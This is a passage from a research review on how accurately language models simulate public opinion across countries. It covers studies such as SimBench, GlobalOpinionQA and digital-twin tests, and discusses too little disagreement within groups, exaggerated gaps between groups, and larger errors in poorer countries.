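so 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. If simulating people is mostly a matter of knowing a lot about them, it should improve along with everything else, and models have improved enormously since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025.

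In SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also simulated African opinion slightly better than European opinion, scoring 47.8 on Afrobarometer and 44.5 on the European Social Survey. But it scored 67.2 on American opinion questions and 19.6 on Latinobarómetro, which covers Latin America.

The correlation is based on only eight models, though even the low end of the 95% interval, about 0.7, would be a strong relationship. A bigger difficulty is that the chat models in SimBench stated what percentage of a group would choose each option, rather than answering as individual members of the group. Their scores therefore support asking a model directly about a public more than they support combining the answers of simulated respondents.

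Newer models are not better simulators in every respect, either. Park and colleagues found little loss of spread in opinion when the older GPT-4o worked from demographic traits, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30% of the real spread. A likely reason comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that training a model to be a helpful assistant raised its score on questions where most people agree and lowered it where opinion was most divided. Many questions about AI risk divide opinion. The Beijing students, for example, split 35% to 43% on whether to pause development.

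### Chile and Singapore

Two studies tested simulated respondents against high-quality surveys from outside the usual American sources. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a randomly sampled Chilean survey and had several models answer 16 of its questions. The models predicted over 90% of individual answers correctly on some questions about trust in institutions. They did best on trust in political parties and Congress, and much worse on whether democracy is always preferable and whether the economy would improve.

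If nine Chileans in ten distrust political parties, though, 90% accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common answer. The models did worse on questions where respondents were more evenly split, which suggests that they predicted the majority view better than individual answers. A question on which most people in China agree, such as whether the government should regulate AI, could produce a high score for the same reason.

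*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. The model received 14 traits for each respondent and answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. On a yes-or-no question with 69% support, an error of that size would be about 18 percentage points.

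The simulated Singaporeans' answers also varied far too little, with only 23% to 24% of the spread in the real answers. Nearly all of them agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, while real respondents were divided. On homosexuality, the simulation kept about 70% of the spread, so GPT-5.4 seems to have had information about that dispute in Singapore. It either lacked information about the disagreement over immigration or didn't use it, and a researcher could not have detected this from its answers alone.

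### Pilots, hypotheses and skipped questions

Most defenders propose using simulations alongside research with real people, not in place of it. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) think that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where false leads do limited harm because later studies with real people will expose them. They point out that GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in the effects of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They also list poor performance outside well-studied populations and questions as one of five unsolved problems, all of which they consider solvable. González-Bustamante and colleagues would use simulation to complement surveys, and Lam and colleagues would use it in Singapore to form hypotheses and test question wording.

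A Korean study shows both the value and the limits of such a pilot. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had two models answer a national survey about the use of digital services. One question described short videos with a term that Koreans associate with subscription services like Netflix. When Kim and Cho reworded it to name YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's simulated respondents who said they watched such videos rose from 31.6% to 76.8%.

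A pilot with Gemini would have flagged the wording as confusing, but in the real survey 69.6% of the people who got the original question said yes, so most of them seem to have understood it. A researcher who trusted the pilot would have lost a little time on an unnecessary revision, but publishing the 31.6% would have badly misinformed readers.

The case for using simulation to generate hypotheses is strongest for people whom researchers can hardly reach. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) used web pages to write cultural profiles of six small societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Yanomami of the Amazon, then had ChatGPT play economic games as a typical member of each. The simulated choices broadly resembled human results where those existed. No such experiments existed for the Yanomami, so the simulation gave anthropologists predictions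 to test. The paper presents the method as a complement to fieldwork. It simulated the Yanomami by running a single profile 100 times, which cannot show how much real Yanomami differ from one another.

Researchers might also use language models to fill in answers that real respondents skipped. An established method for this is multiple imputation, which estimates each missing answer several times from the answers people did give. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, compared the approaches on more than 5 million filled-in answers from four opinion surveys and concluded that multiple imputation remains the better default. The argument for simulation is strongest when nobody in a country has answered the question, because multiple imputation then has no answers to estimate from.

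### When a rough estimate is better than none

A government or company that must decide without a survey will still guess at public opinion. It may assume that Nigerians think like Kenyans, or apply American figures because those are the ones it has. To be useful, a simulated public only has to be more accurate than that guess. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It suggests using models for provisional estimates where survey money is scarce, and sending interviewers to the places where the estimates are least certain.

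Powdthavee and Geiger tested four language models against a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and guessed how many of their compatriots would do the same. On average, their guesses were 28.7 percentage points too low. The models had to estimate these guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told only the name of the country, missed by 7.6 points on average. When it also had facts about the country, including how many people really were willing to pay, it missed by about 5 points, as did an ordinary regression.

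These are good results for a cheap model, though less remarkable than they look. Anyone who knew the worldwide gap could subtract 28.7 points from each country's real willingness to pay and miss by only about 7 points, judging by how much the gap varies between countries. The models may also have memorized the answers, because the survey results came out before several of them finished training. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped country names but kept the other facts, accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against memorization. However, that test does not cover the prompts that contained only a country name, which are the closest match to a country without a survey.

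One way to judge an error is to ask how many real people it would take to do as well. For a random sample of $n$ people and a true share $p$, the average miss is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With opinion evenly split, a random sample of 28 people would miss by 7.6 points on average. Kim and Cho's simulated Koreans missed by 14 to 17 points, which is the average error of a random sample of six to eight people. A defender can fairly reply that random samples are hard to draw, and that a real online panel may have biases that enlarging it would not remove. Even so, a few dozen well-chosen interviews are feasible in most countries.

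Kim and Cho tested how much a simulation adds to a small survey. They corrected the simulated answers with real ones and estimated the use of digital services by sex and age group. With fewer than about 250 to 860 real answers, depending on the model, the corrected simulation beat a good estimate from the real answers alone, but by 2.3 points at most. With more real answers than that, leaving the simulation out worked better.

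With no real answers at all, the difficulty is deciding how far to trust the model. Someone who already has a guess should average it with the simulated result. If the errors of the two are unrelated and neither leans in a known direction, the best weight for the simulation is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the typical error of the guess and $\sigma_m$ that of the model. Suppose the guess is typically off by 10 points. A model that is off by 7.6 points should then get 63% of the weight, and one that is off by 17 points should get 26%. A rough estimate can therefore still be worth having, but only to someone with some idea of how rough it is.

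A simulation's error is hard to estimate without a survey. Given only country names, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 13 points and Claude by 7.6. Adding the true willingness to pay made Claude more accurate but raised GPT-4o mini's error from 9 points to nearly 14. Nobody could have known beforehand which model to choose or how much information to give it. Errors measured in countries that do have surveys may not apply elsewhere, because all four models did worse in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Those countries often have the least survey data, so an estimate based on surveyed countries would probably be too low.

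China, by contrast, has plenty of survey data on general attitudes to AI, so simulations of those attitudes should be compared with the latest survey rather than with having no data. An average error of 14 points would usually leave the 34-point gap between Chinese and American optimism visible, but it could hide the 14-point gap between China and India. The "better than nothing" argument does apply to Chinese views of extinction and loss of control, because the student survey is a poor substitute for a national sample. But a model's error on questions with known answers, such as worry about job loss, may not match its error on extinction. The Chilean models were excellent on trust in parties and poor on the economic outlook, with the same respondents and prompts. A simulated answer about extinction could help a researcher decide what to ask in a Chinese survey, but it would not have a credible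 margin of error.

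## The case that simulated publics fail in every country

Some researchers think a language model that simulates Chinese or Nigerian opinion badly also simulates American opinion badly, in the same ways and for the same reasons.

Many people could fit the same description of a survey respondent, and they disagree with each other. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, argue that a language model answers more like a judge than like one of these people. It uses a few facts in the description to work out what such a person would typically think. If they are right, simulated answers should vary too little among people with the same description and depend too much on the description itself.

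### ChatGPT and American voters

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found both faults under conditions that should have suited the model, using a famous American survey from years that ChatGPT's training data covered. They wrote persona prompts for 7,530 of the survey's respondents, ran each prompt about 30 times, and had ChatGPT 3.5 rate groups such as liberals and Muslims from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

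Each overall average was within one standard deviation of the real one, a loose standard, and the groups came out in roughly the right order. But the simulation exaggerated political hostility. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind reached 10 to 20 points.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how strongly a trait such as education is associated with an opinion among people who are otherwise alike. In 48% of cases, the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and 32% of those (about 15% of all cases) had the opposite sign.

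These errors would also spoil a pilot study, which is one of the uses that defenders recommend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ in an average, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

respondents, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a study of whether American partisans had grown more hostile to the other side since 2012. ChatGPT made the change too large (12.5 points instead of 7.8) and the standard deviation too small (16.1 instead of 31.4). A researcher who relied on it would have recruited 16 people for a study that needed 129.

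### Too little disagreement within groups, too much between them

Suchecki and Florès found the same two faults in models newer than the long-obsolete ChatGPT 3.5. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each person's traits and personal values, then compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's actual answers.

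Among the real Europeans, the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. The other 81% was disagreement among people with similar personas. In the same units, the persona accounted for 0.617 of the real variance in Gemini's answers and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's. As a share of each model's own variance, those figures were 69.5% and 73.1%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives each model's total variance, and subtraction gives what is left within personas:

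| Variance, with the real total set at 1 | Between personas | Within personas | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real Europeans | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's answers have about three times the real variance between personas but only a third of the real variance within them. These errors largely offset each other, so its total variance is 0.89 times the real figure and would pass a check of the total alone. Running the same prompt repeatedly does not restore the missing disagreement, since it added only 12% of the variance that real people show within personas.

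Chen and colleagues found that simulations can greatly exaggerate the gaps between groups. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differ by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated respondents differed by 74. Anyone who relied on these simulations would wrongly conclude that confidence in banks is highly partisan in America and that people around the world are sharply divided over welfare by education.

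Their summary figures are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the typical gap between the highest and lowest group 2.3 times too large on American questions and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey. But the human figures came from the full surveys, while the simulated ones came from only about 100 people per question. Small groups differ by chance, so even if seven groups of 14 people all had a true share of 20%, the highest and lowest would still be nearly 30 points apart on average. The problem is worst for comparisons between countries, because about 90 simulated people per question were spread across 63 countries. Chance can't explain the result for banks, though, because it would account for about 6% of the variation, not 67%.

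Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that does not sell simulations, tested digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from a large amount of information about one real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins did a poor job of estimating the American public's mood and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, which are the two faults in the table above.

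The errors for Republicans and Black Americans show that a simulated public can misrepresent people even in the United States, the country best covered by models' training data. They do not show that simulations are equally inaccurate for everyone. If accuracy differs between groups of Americans, it could differ between countries too.

Exaggerated gaps between groups are also less universal than flattening. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. They changed only one fact in a persona, such as whether the person was a manager. Changing the role moved the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and others. For education, the simulated difference was smaller than the real one (0.33 against 0.44). The most extreme exaggeration in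 the American studies involved politics, which has little to do with how people feel about their jobs. Opinion on AI in China may be closer to the Lithuanian case, unless a model treats the country label as a political identity.

### A few facts decide most answers

The European study also shows which parts of a persona prompt most affect a model's answers. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in real people's. The persona detail closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. Country had less influence than it does among real Europeans.

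When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from the persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three eliminated about half the variation that the persona had explained. Bisbee and colleagues found something similar in ChatGPT, whose errors were practically the same with the full persona as with political facts alone.

A simulator that relies on a few facts for every question will make a person's opinions fit together too neatly. One way to measure this is to ask how many independent opinions it would take to produce the pattern of answers. Statisticians can break the correlations between 15 answers into 15 unrelated patterns, where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation that pattern $j$ accounts for. The effective number of dimensions is then

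$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

which is 15 if no answer is related to any other and 1 if a single underlying opinion settles them all. Real Europeans scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31.

For AI risk, this would mean losing people with mixed views. A simulator that assigns each person a positive or negative view of AI and makes every answer match it would leave out most of the Beijing students who were hopeful about AI but still wanted a pause, even if its totals for each question were right.

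### Option order, wording and missing "don't knows"

Chen and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options without changing the description of the person in the prompt. About 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the American questions changed, as did 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran an identical prompt twice. On the World Values Survey, 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's changed. Rewriting the persona as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of answers to the American questions.

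Option order also affects real people's answers, so some change in a model's answers would be realistic if it matched theirs. But an arbitrary choice of order can affect a study's conclusion. Haiku's accuracy on the American questions rose from 58.7% to 60.6% when the options were reversed, which turned a near-tie with the lookup table's 58.9% into a small lead.

The same prompt can also give different results a few months later. Bisbee and colleagues ran one in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On average, a rating of 20 in April became about 34 in July, while a rating of 80 barely changed. A company tracking opinion this way would have reported a drop in public hostility that came from a software update.

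Simulated respondents also give an opinion on nearly every question. The survey company Verasight compared several models with a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. FlowingData, a website about data and statistics, reports that about 3% of the people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in results like this one.

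Losing 3% of answers does little harm, but the damage would be greater on less familiar subjects, where more people are undecided. Among the Beijing students, 35% supported a six-month pause in AI development, 43% opposed it and 22% did neither. If a simulation divided the undecided students in proportion to the others, it would report 45% for and 55% against, showing a majority against the pause when only 43% of the students opposed it.

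### Richer personas

Defenders reply that most of these studies used personas with little detail. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of that reply. The participants were 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They and their digital twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which had 164 outcomes on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale.

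| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were no more accurate than personas with 14 traits, as the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. An accuracy of 0.748 is also less impressive than it sounds, because random choice scores 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

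These results seem to contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations became much more accurate with interviews and survey answers. The most likely explanation is that simulations are more accurate when the persona information is closely related to the question. Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the interviews, but a person who has talked for two hours about their life and society has still revealed a good deal about their politics and religion. Many of Peng's new studies were less closely related to anything the people being simulated had said about themselves. That would also explain why Park's interviews did not help with economic games, since it is presumably hard to predict how people play them from their life stories.

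Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including flattening, biased averages and opinions that follow ideology too closely. The richest personas closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people, which shows that the short prompts caused part of the distortion. The rest of the gap remained, even with one of the strongest models of 2026 and more information than any ordinary survey collects.

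The improvement may not be due entirely to the language model. An ordinary statistical method predicted 72.6% of answers correctly from the same people's demographic traits and other survey answers, practically the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers. The statistical method had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, while Claude had seen none. Only the language model can be used when nobody has answered the question yet.

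### Newer models

The 2026 results suggest that more capable models alone won't fix persona prompting. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the importance of demographic traits nearly twice as much as the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. When they asked for single answers, the larger of their two Llama models also exaggerated it more than the smaller one.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored their 37 models on how well the simulated data reproduced the statistical properties of the Lithuanian survey, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical model with no knowledge of language, which copied the spread and correlations of other respondents' answers, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. For the typical model, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated questionnaire could also tell which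 was which about 99% of the time.

Verasight's later tests had similar results. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding more data about voters did not reliably improve accuracy, and one estimate of opinion on immigration was off by 11.3 points. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company tried to build the strongest simulation it could. That simulation got the overall results right on a few prominent partisan questions but failed on almost everything else and on subgroups.

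Elections are the easiest case for simulation because party loyalty predicts votes so well. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. The simulated polls did only a little worse, but 14 races are too few to say how large the difference would be in another year.

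This means that a defender can no longer dismiss failures of persona prompting as a problem with old models. It doesn't refute the evidence from SimBench, though, that more capable models are better at estimating a group's answers directly.

### Good averages from bad individuals

Another reply is that a simulated public doesn't need to predict each person's view correctly, because a poll measures what share of people hold a view, and errors about individuals can cancel out.

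The European study gives this reply some support. Suchecki and Florès used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each persona. Gemini's answers correlated with that estimate at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The models' correlations with the answers of the particular person behind each persona were only 0.28 and 0.26. A simulator can therefore be better than a real respondent at showing what people of a certain kind usually think, but nearly useless for showing what one of them thinks. The general fault explains both the good averages and the bad individual answers.

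Chen and colleagues also got close to the real distributions when they asked for probabilities instead of single answers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, this change lowered Sonnet's score from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American questions and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the World Values Survey.

But averages can be wrong too. Peng's digital twins missed the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues say this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Suchecki and Florès found that each model also shifted all its answers by a certain amount, so a model can rank groups correctly and still score every group too high. The 2026 results weaken the reply but don't refute it. Averages are much more accurate than individual answers, but a researcher still has to check them.

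### What this view predicts for China

If the fault is common to all countries, a simulation of Chinese opinion on AI should make the same errors as simulations of American opinion. It should show too little disagreement among people of the same age, job and education, too few undecided people, and opinions about different risks that are too strongly correlated. It should also exaggerate the gaps between groups on politically charged questions.

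The view also predicts the size of the errors. In China, 69% of respondents told Gillespie and colleagues that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. On a yes-or-no question with that level of support, an error of 0.35 standard deviations is about 16 percentage points, so a simulation could easily give 53% or 85%. In the United States, where 35% of respondents said the benefits outweigh the risks, the same error is about 17 points. GPT-5.4's average error for Singapore, 0.4 standard deviations, is not much larger than its average error for the United States.

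Comparisons between the two countries could still be accurate. If a model overstates how positive people are about AI by about the same amount in both countries, the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one country's result from the other's, and the 34-point gap remains. If the model errs in opposite directions in the two countries, the gap could nearly vanish or double.

In Chen's results, four language models trailed a lookup table by similar margins on American questions and on the World Values Survey when scored by mean absolute error, which gives credit for near misses. Their errors were 6% to 26% larger than the lookup table's on the American questions and 5% to 18% larger on the World Values Survey. The models fell much further behind on the World Values Survey when scored by exact matches, which seems to count against equal errors. But exact matches are harder there, because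 most of the survey's questions have ten answer options, while the American ones have two to four.

So the apparent disadvantage outside the United States disappears, at least relative to a simple baseline. This is the best evidence here that the errors are of similar size everywhere, but it is weak. Only three of the American questions had ordered answers that allowed the comparison, and an average over 63 countries could hide a much larger error for China. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions about AI for both countries. If the simulated Chinese answers were consistently further from the human benchmark than the American ones, a general failure to simulate publics would not fully explain the errors.

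## The case that they fail non-Western publics more

Several researchers argue that language models simulate public opinion least reliably outside the West, because most of their training text and most of the people who rate their answers are Western. If they are right, errors will not cancel out in a comparison of simulated Chinese and American opinion, because the Chinese results will be less accurate.

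### From training text to country label

The proposed explanation is a shortage of training text from non-Western countries. People in rich countries with good internet access have written much of what is online, often in English, so a model learns from many more Americans giving opinions than Nigerians. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic researchers report that most of the training text for one of the company's own models was in English, but they do not say how much came from each country. Researchers therefore use a country's income or internet access as a rough substitute for the amount of text it contributes, and the claim that a shortage of text causes bad simulations is an inference from those figures.

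Preference training could add to the imbalance. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The raters for Anthropic's model were mainly North Americans. If they favoured answers that sounded right to them, the model should have moved towards North American opinion. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. They tested only one company's models and gave few details, but their result is direct evidence against the assumption, made in many accounts, that this training moves models towards the raters' opinions.

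The last step is the country label. When a persona prompt says that someone lives in China, the model relies on what its training text associates with China. If foreigners wrote most of that text, the simulated answer will reflect their picture of the country. Researchers have measured how much a label changes the answers, but they have not traced the changes to foreigners' writing.

### What GlobalOpinionQA found

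Durmus and colleagues ran the best-known early test. They built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey had asked in many countries. They then gave the questions to a single model, now long obsolete, and measured how similar its answers were to each country's response distribution.

With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. English training text does not easily explain the match with South American countries. Even the closest match could be poor. When the model had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model underestimated support for the economy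 in all three countries, by about twice as much in Russia as in the United States.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. Its answers moved towards opinion in the named country, and those for China and Russia came to resemble Chinese and Russian opinion more than any other country's. On some questions, though, naming the country made the answers less accurate. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. With no country named, the model chose that answer 0.8% of the time, about 30 points too low. When asked how a Russian would respond, it chose that answer 73.9% of the time, about 43 points too high, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

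Translating the questions shifted the model's answers toward a country's opinion much less than naming the country did. The researchers tried Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers in Russian were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. One question asked whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. In Turkish, the model's answer favored free speech. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it favored letting the government stop such calls, as 57% of real Turkish respondents did.

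### What the country label contributes

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, isolated the effect of the label. The human benchmark was the European Social Survey, with 42 questions and 30 countries, and two small open models simulated 685 respondents from each country. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. These are the medians across questions for the better model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

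| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
| --- | --- |
| Gender and age | −0.03 |
| Gender, age and country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 traits, including country | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, without a language model | 0.55 |

Naming the country produced the whole improvement from −0.03 to 0.52, and adding more about the person did not help. Within each country, the correlation between simulated and real individual answers was typically about 0.03, while a regression on five demographic traits reached 0.21. Simulated Bulgarians therefore gave the answers the model associated with Bulgaria, almost regardless of who they were, which Wang calls a country-level assumption.

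The simulations are better at ranking countries than at estimating what people in them think. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated country averages were typically off by 0.180, while estimates made by averaging a country's neighbours were typically off by 0.056. A researcher who already has surveys from nearby countries would do better to use those.

The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. On 10 of them, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers. When Wang explained in the prompt what the lowest and highest numbers meant, the country label improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in that test. Surveys about AI often number their options from "very worried" to "not at all worried", so a simulation whose prompt gave only the numbers could rank the most worried countries as the least worried.

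Wang's study covers only European countries and Israel, so it cannot show whether labels work less well for China or Nigeria. It also cannot show whether the model learned from real survey results or from stereotypes that happen to be roughly right. Wang cites research on 49 cultures in which people shared stereotypes of a nation's character that did not match the personality traits of the people who lived there.

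Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested labels on a more varied group of countries: Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They asked how different the simulated countries were from one another. For each question $q$, they took the response distribution $p_{c,q}$ of each country $c$ and measured its distance $D$ from the average distribution $\bar p_q$ of all the countries. With $C$ countries and $Q$ questions, the overall figure is

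$$\mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{QC}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} D(p_{c,q},\,\bar p_q)$$

and dividing the simulated figure by the human one shows whether the simulation exaggerates national differences (above 100%) or shrinks them (below 100%).

When the prompt said only where the person was born and lived, the result on six World Values Survey questions ranged from 184% to 461%, depending on the model. With long, detailed personas, it ranged from 14% to 28%. The long personas may have shrunk the differences partly because the researchers drew the personal details without regard to country.

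These results seem to conflict with Wang's finding that country averages were too close together even when the prompt contained little besides the label. The likely reason is that Wang compared averages, while Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions. If every simulated Kenyan answers 6 and every simulated German answers 7, the averages are close but the distributions do not overlap. Too little disagreement within each country can therefore make the countries look very different when whole distributions are compared.

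For AI risk, a short prompt could make nearly every simulated Chinese respondent optimistic and nearly every simulated American pessimistic, while a long one could almost remove the difference. Neither result would show that the model simulates Chinese opinion less accurately than American opinion. Researchers have to compare its accuracy across countries to establish that.

### Larger errors in poorer countries

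In an early comparison, Qu and Wang (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate respondents from the United States, Sweden, Singapore, Brazil, Japan and South Africa. The simulated respondents answered a World Values Survey question about whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. Their agreement with real answers, measured by kappa (where 0 is no better than chance), was 0.239 for Americans, 0.024 for Japanese respondents and 0.006 for South Africans.

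The difference is large, but one question asked in six countries is weak evidence. The personas also included facts such as whether someone belonged to an environmental organisation. If those facts predict an American's answer better than a South African's, even a perfect simulator would score higher in the United States.

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test, using 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. Four models received up to 46 facts about each person, including country, income and health, and predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality.

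The models also made countries too similar. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models put most countries within half a point of the American level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the dissatisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

This kind of compression can produce unequal errors even if a model treats every country by the same rule. Suppose it starts from a standard answer $a_0$ and moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the true answer $a_c$ for country $c$. Its error is then

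$$|\hat a_c - a_c| = (1-\lambda)\,|a_c - a_0|$$

so countries far from the standard answer have the largest errors. The simulated range of life satisfaction was about a third of the real one, which suggests a $\lambda$ of roughly one third.

If a model did the same with opinions about AI, its errors would depend heavily on its standard answer. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 35% of Americans and 69% of Chinese respondents said the benefits outweigh the risks. A model that used the American figure as its standard answer would be right about Americans but put the Chinese share at about 46%, 23 points too low. If its standard answer were halfway between the two figures, it would be off by about 11 points for both countries. Western training text could therefore make simulations of China less accurate by setting the standard answer, even if the model moved the same fraction of the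 way from that answer toward each country's actual opinion.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tried to correct one of these errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku had put life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe at or above the American level. The researchers added a sentence saying that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere. Claude's estimates for all four countries fell, and its errors there shrank but did not disappear. This supports the idea that the model lacked information about these countries or did not use it. However, the added sentence also changed Claude's errors in Latin America, even though it did not mention that region.

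### Wealth, not the number of people online

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeated the Global Preference Survey with simulated respondents. The survey measured six traits, including patience, trust and willingness to take risks. Eight models answered as about 70,000 of its participants from 74 countries. Most of the prompts were in the main local language.

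The simulated answers were modestly related to those of the real individuals, and the models captured many differences between men and women and between young and old. They did worse on differences between countries. Earlier research had reported 35 country-level relationships, for example that people in richer countries are more patient. The best model, GPT-4o, reproduced 13 of them and the worst reproduced one. At the individual level, the best models reproduced 14 of 18 relationships.

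The models were more accurate in countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure. Population size and the number of internet users made little or no difference. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training-data explanation, in which a country that produces more text gets a better simulation. China and India have the most internet users, so under that explanation they should have had an advantage.

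The explanation could still hold if users in richer countries write more, or if companies filter out much of the text from poorer ones, but neither study measured these possibilities. The link with income is also small in absolute terms. In a country ten times as rich, the correlation between simulated and real answers was about 0.02 higher, although the correlations were low everywhere.

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) found more mixed results in two rich non-Western countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real people there and in the United States on sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably close to the real ones in all three countries, but the correlations between them tended to be weaker for the Saudis and Emiratis.

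However, one error was larger for Americans than for people in the two Gulf states. Simulated respondents in all three countries were more progressive and more financially literate than real people. A researcher who checked only this error would conclude that GPT-4 simulates Saudis better than Americans.

### Weak surveys can look like weak simulations

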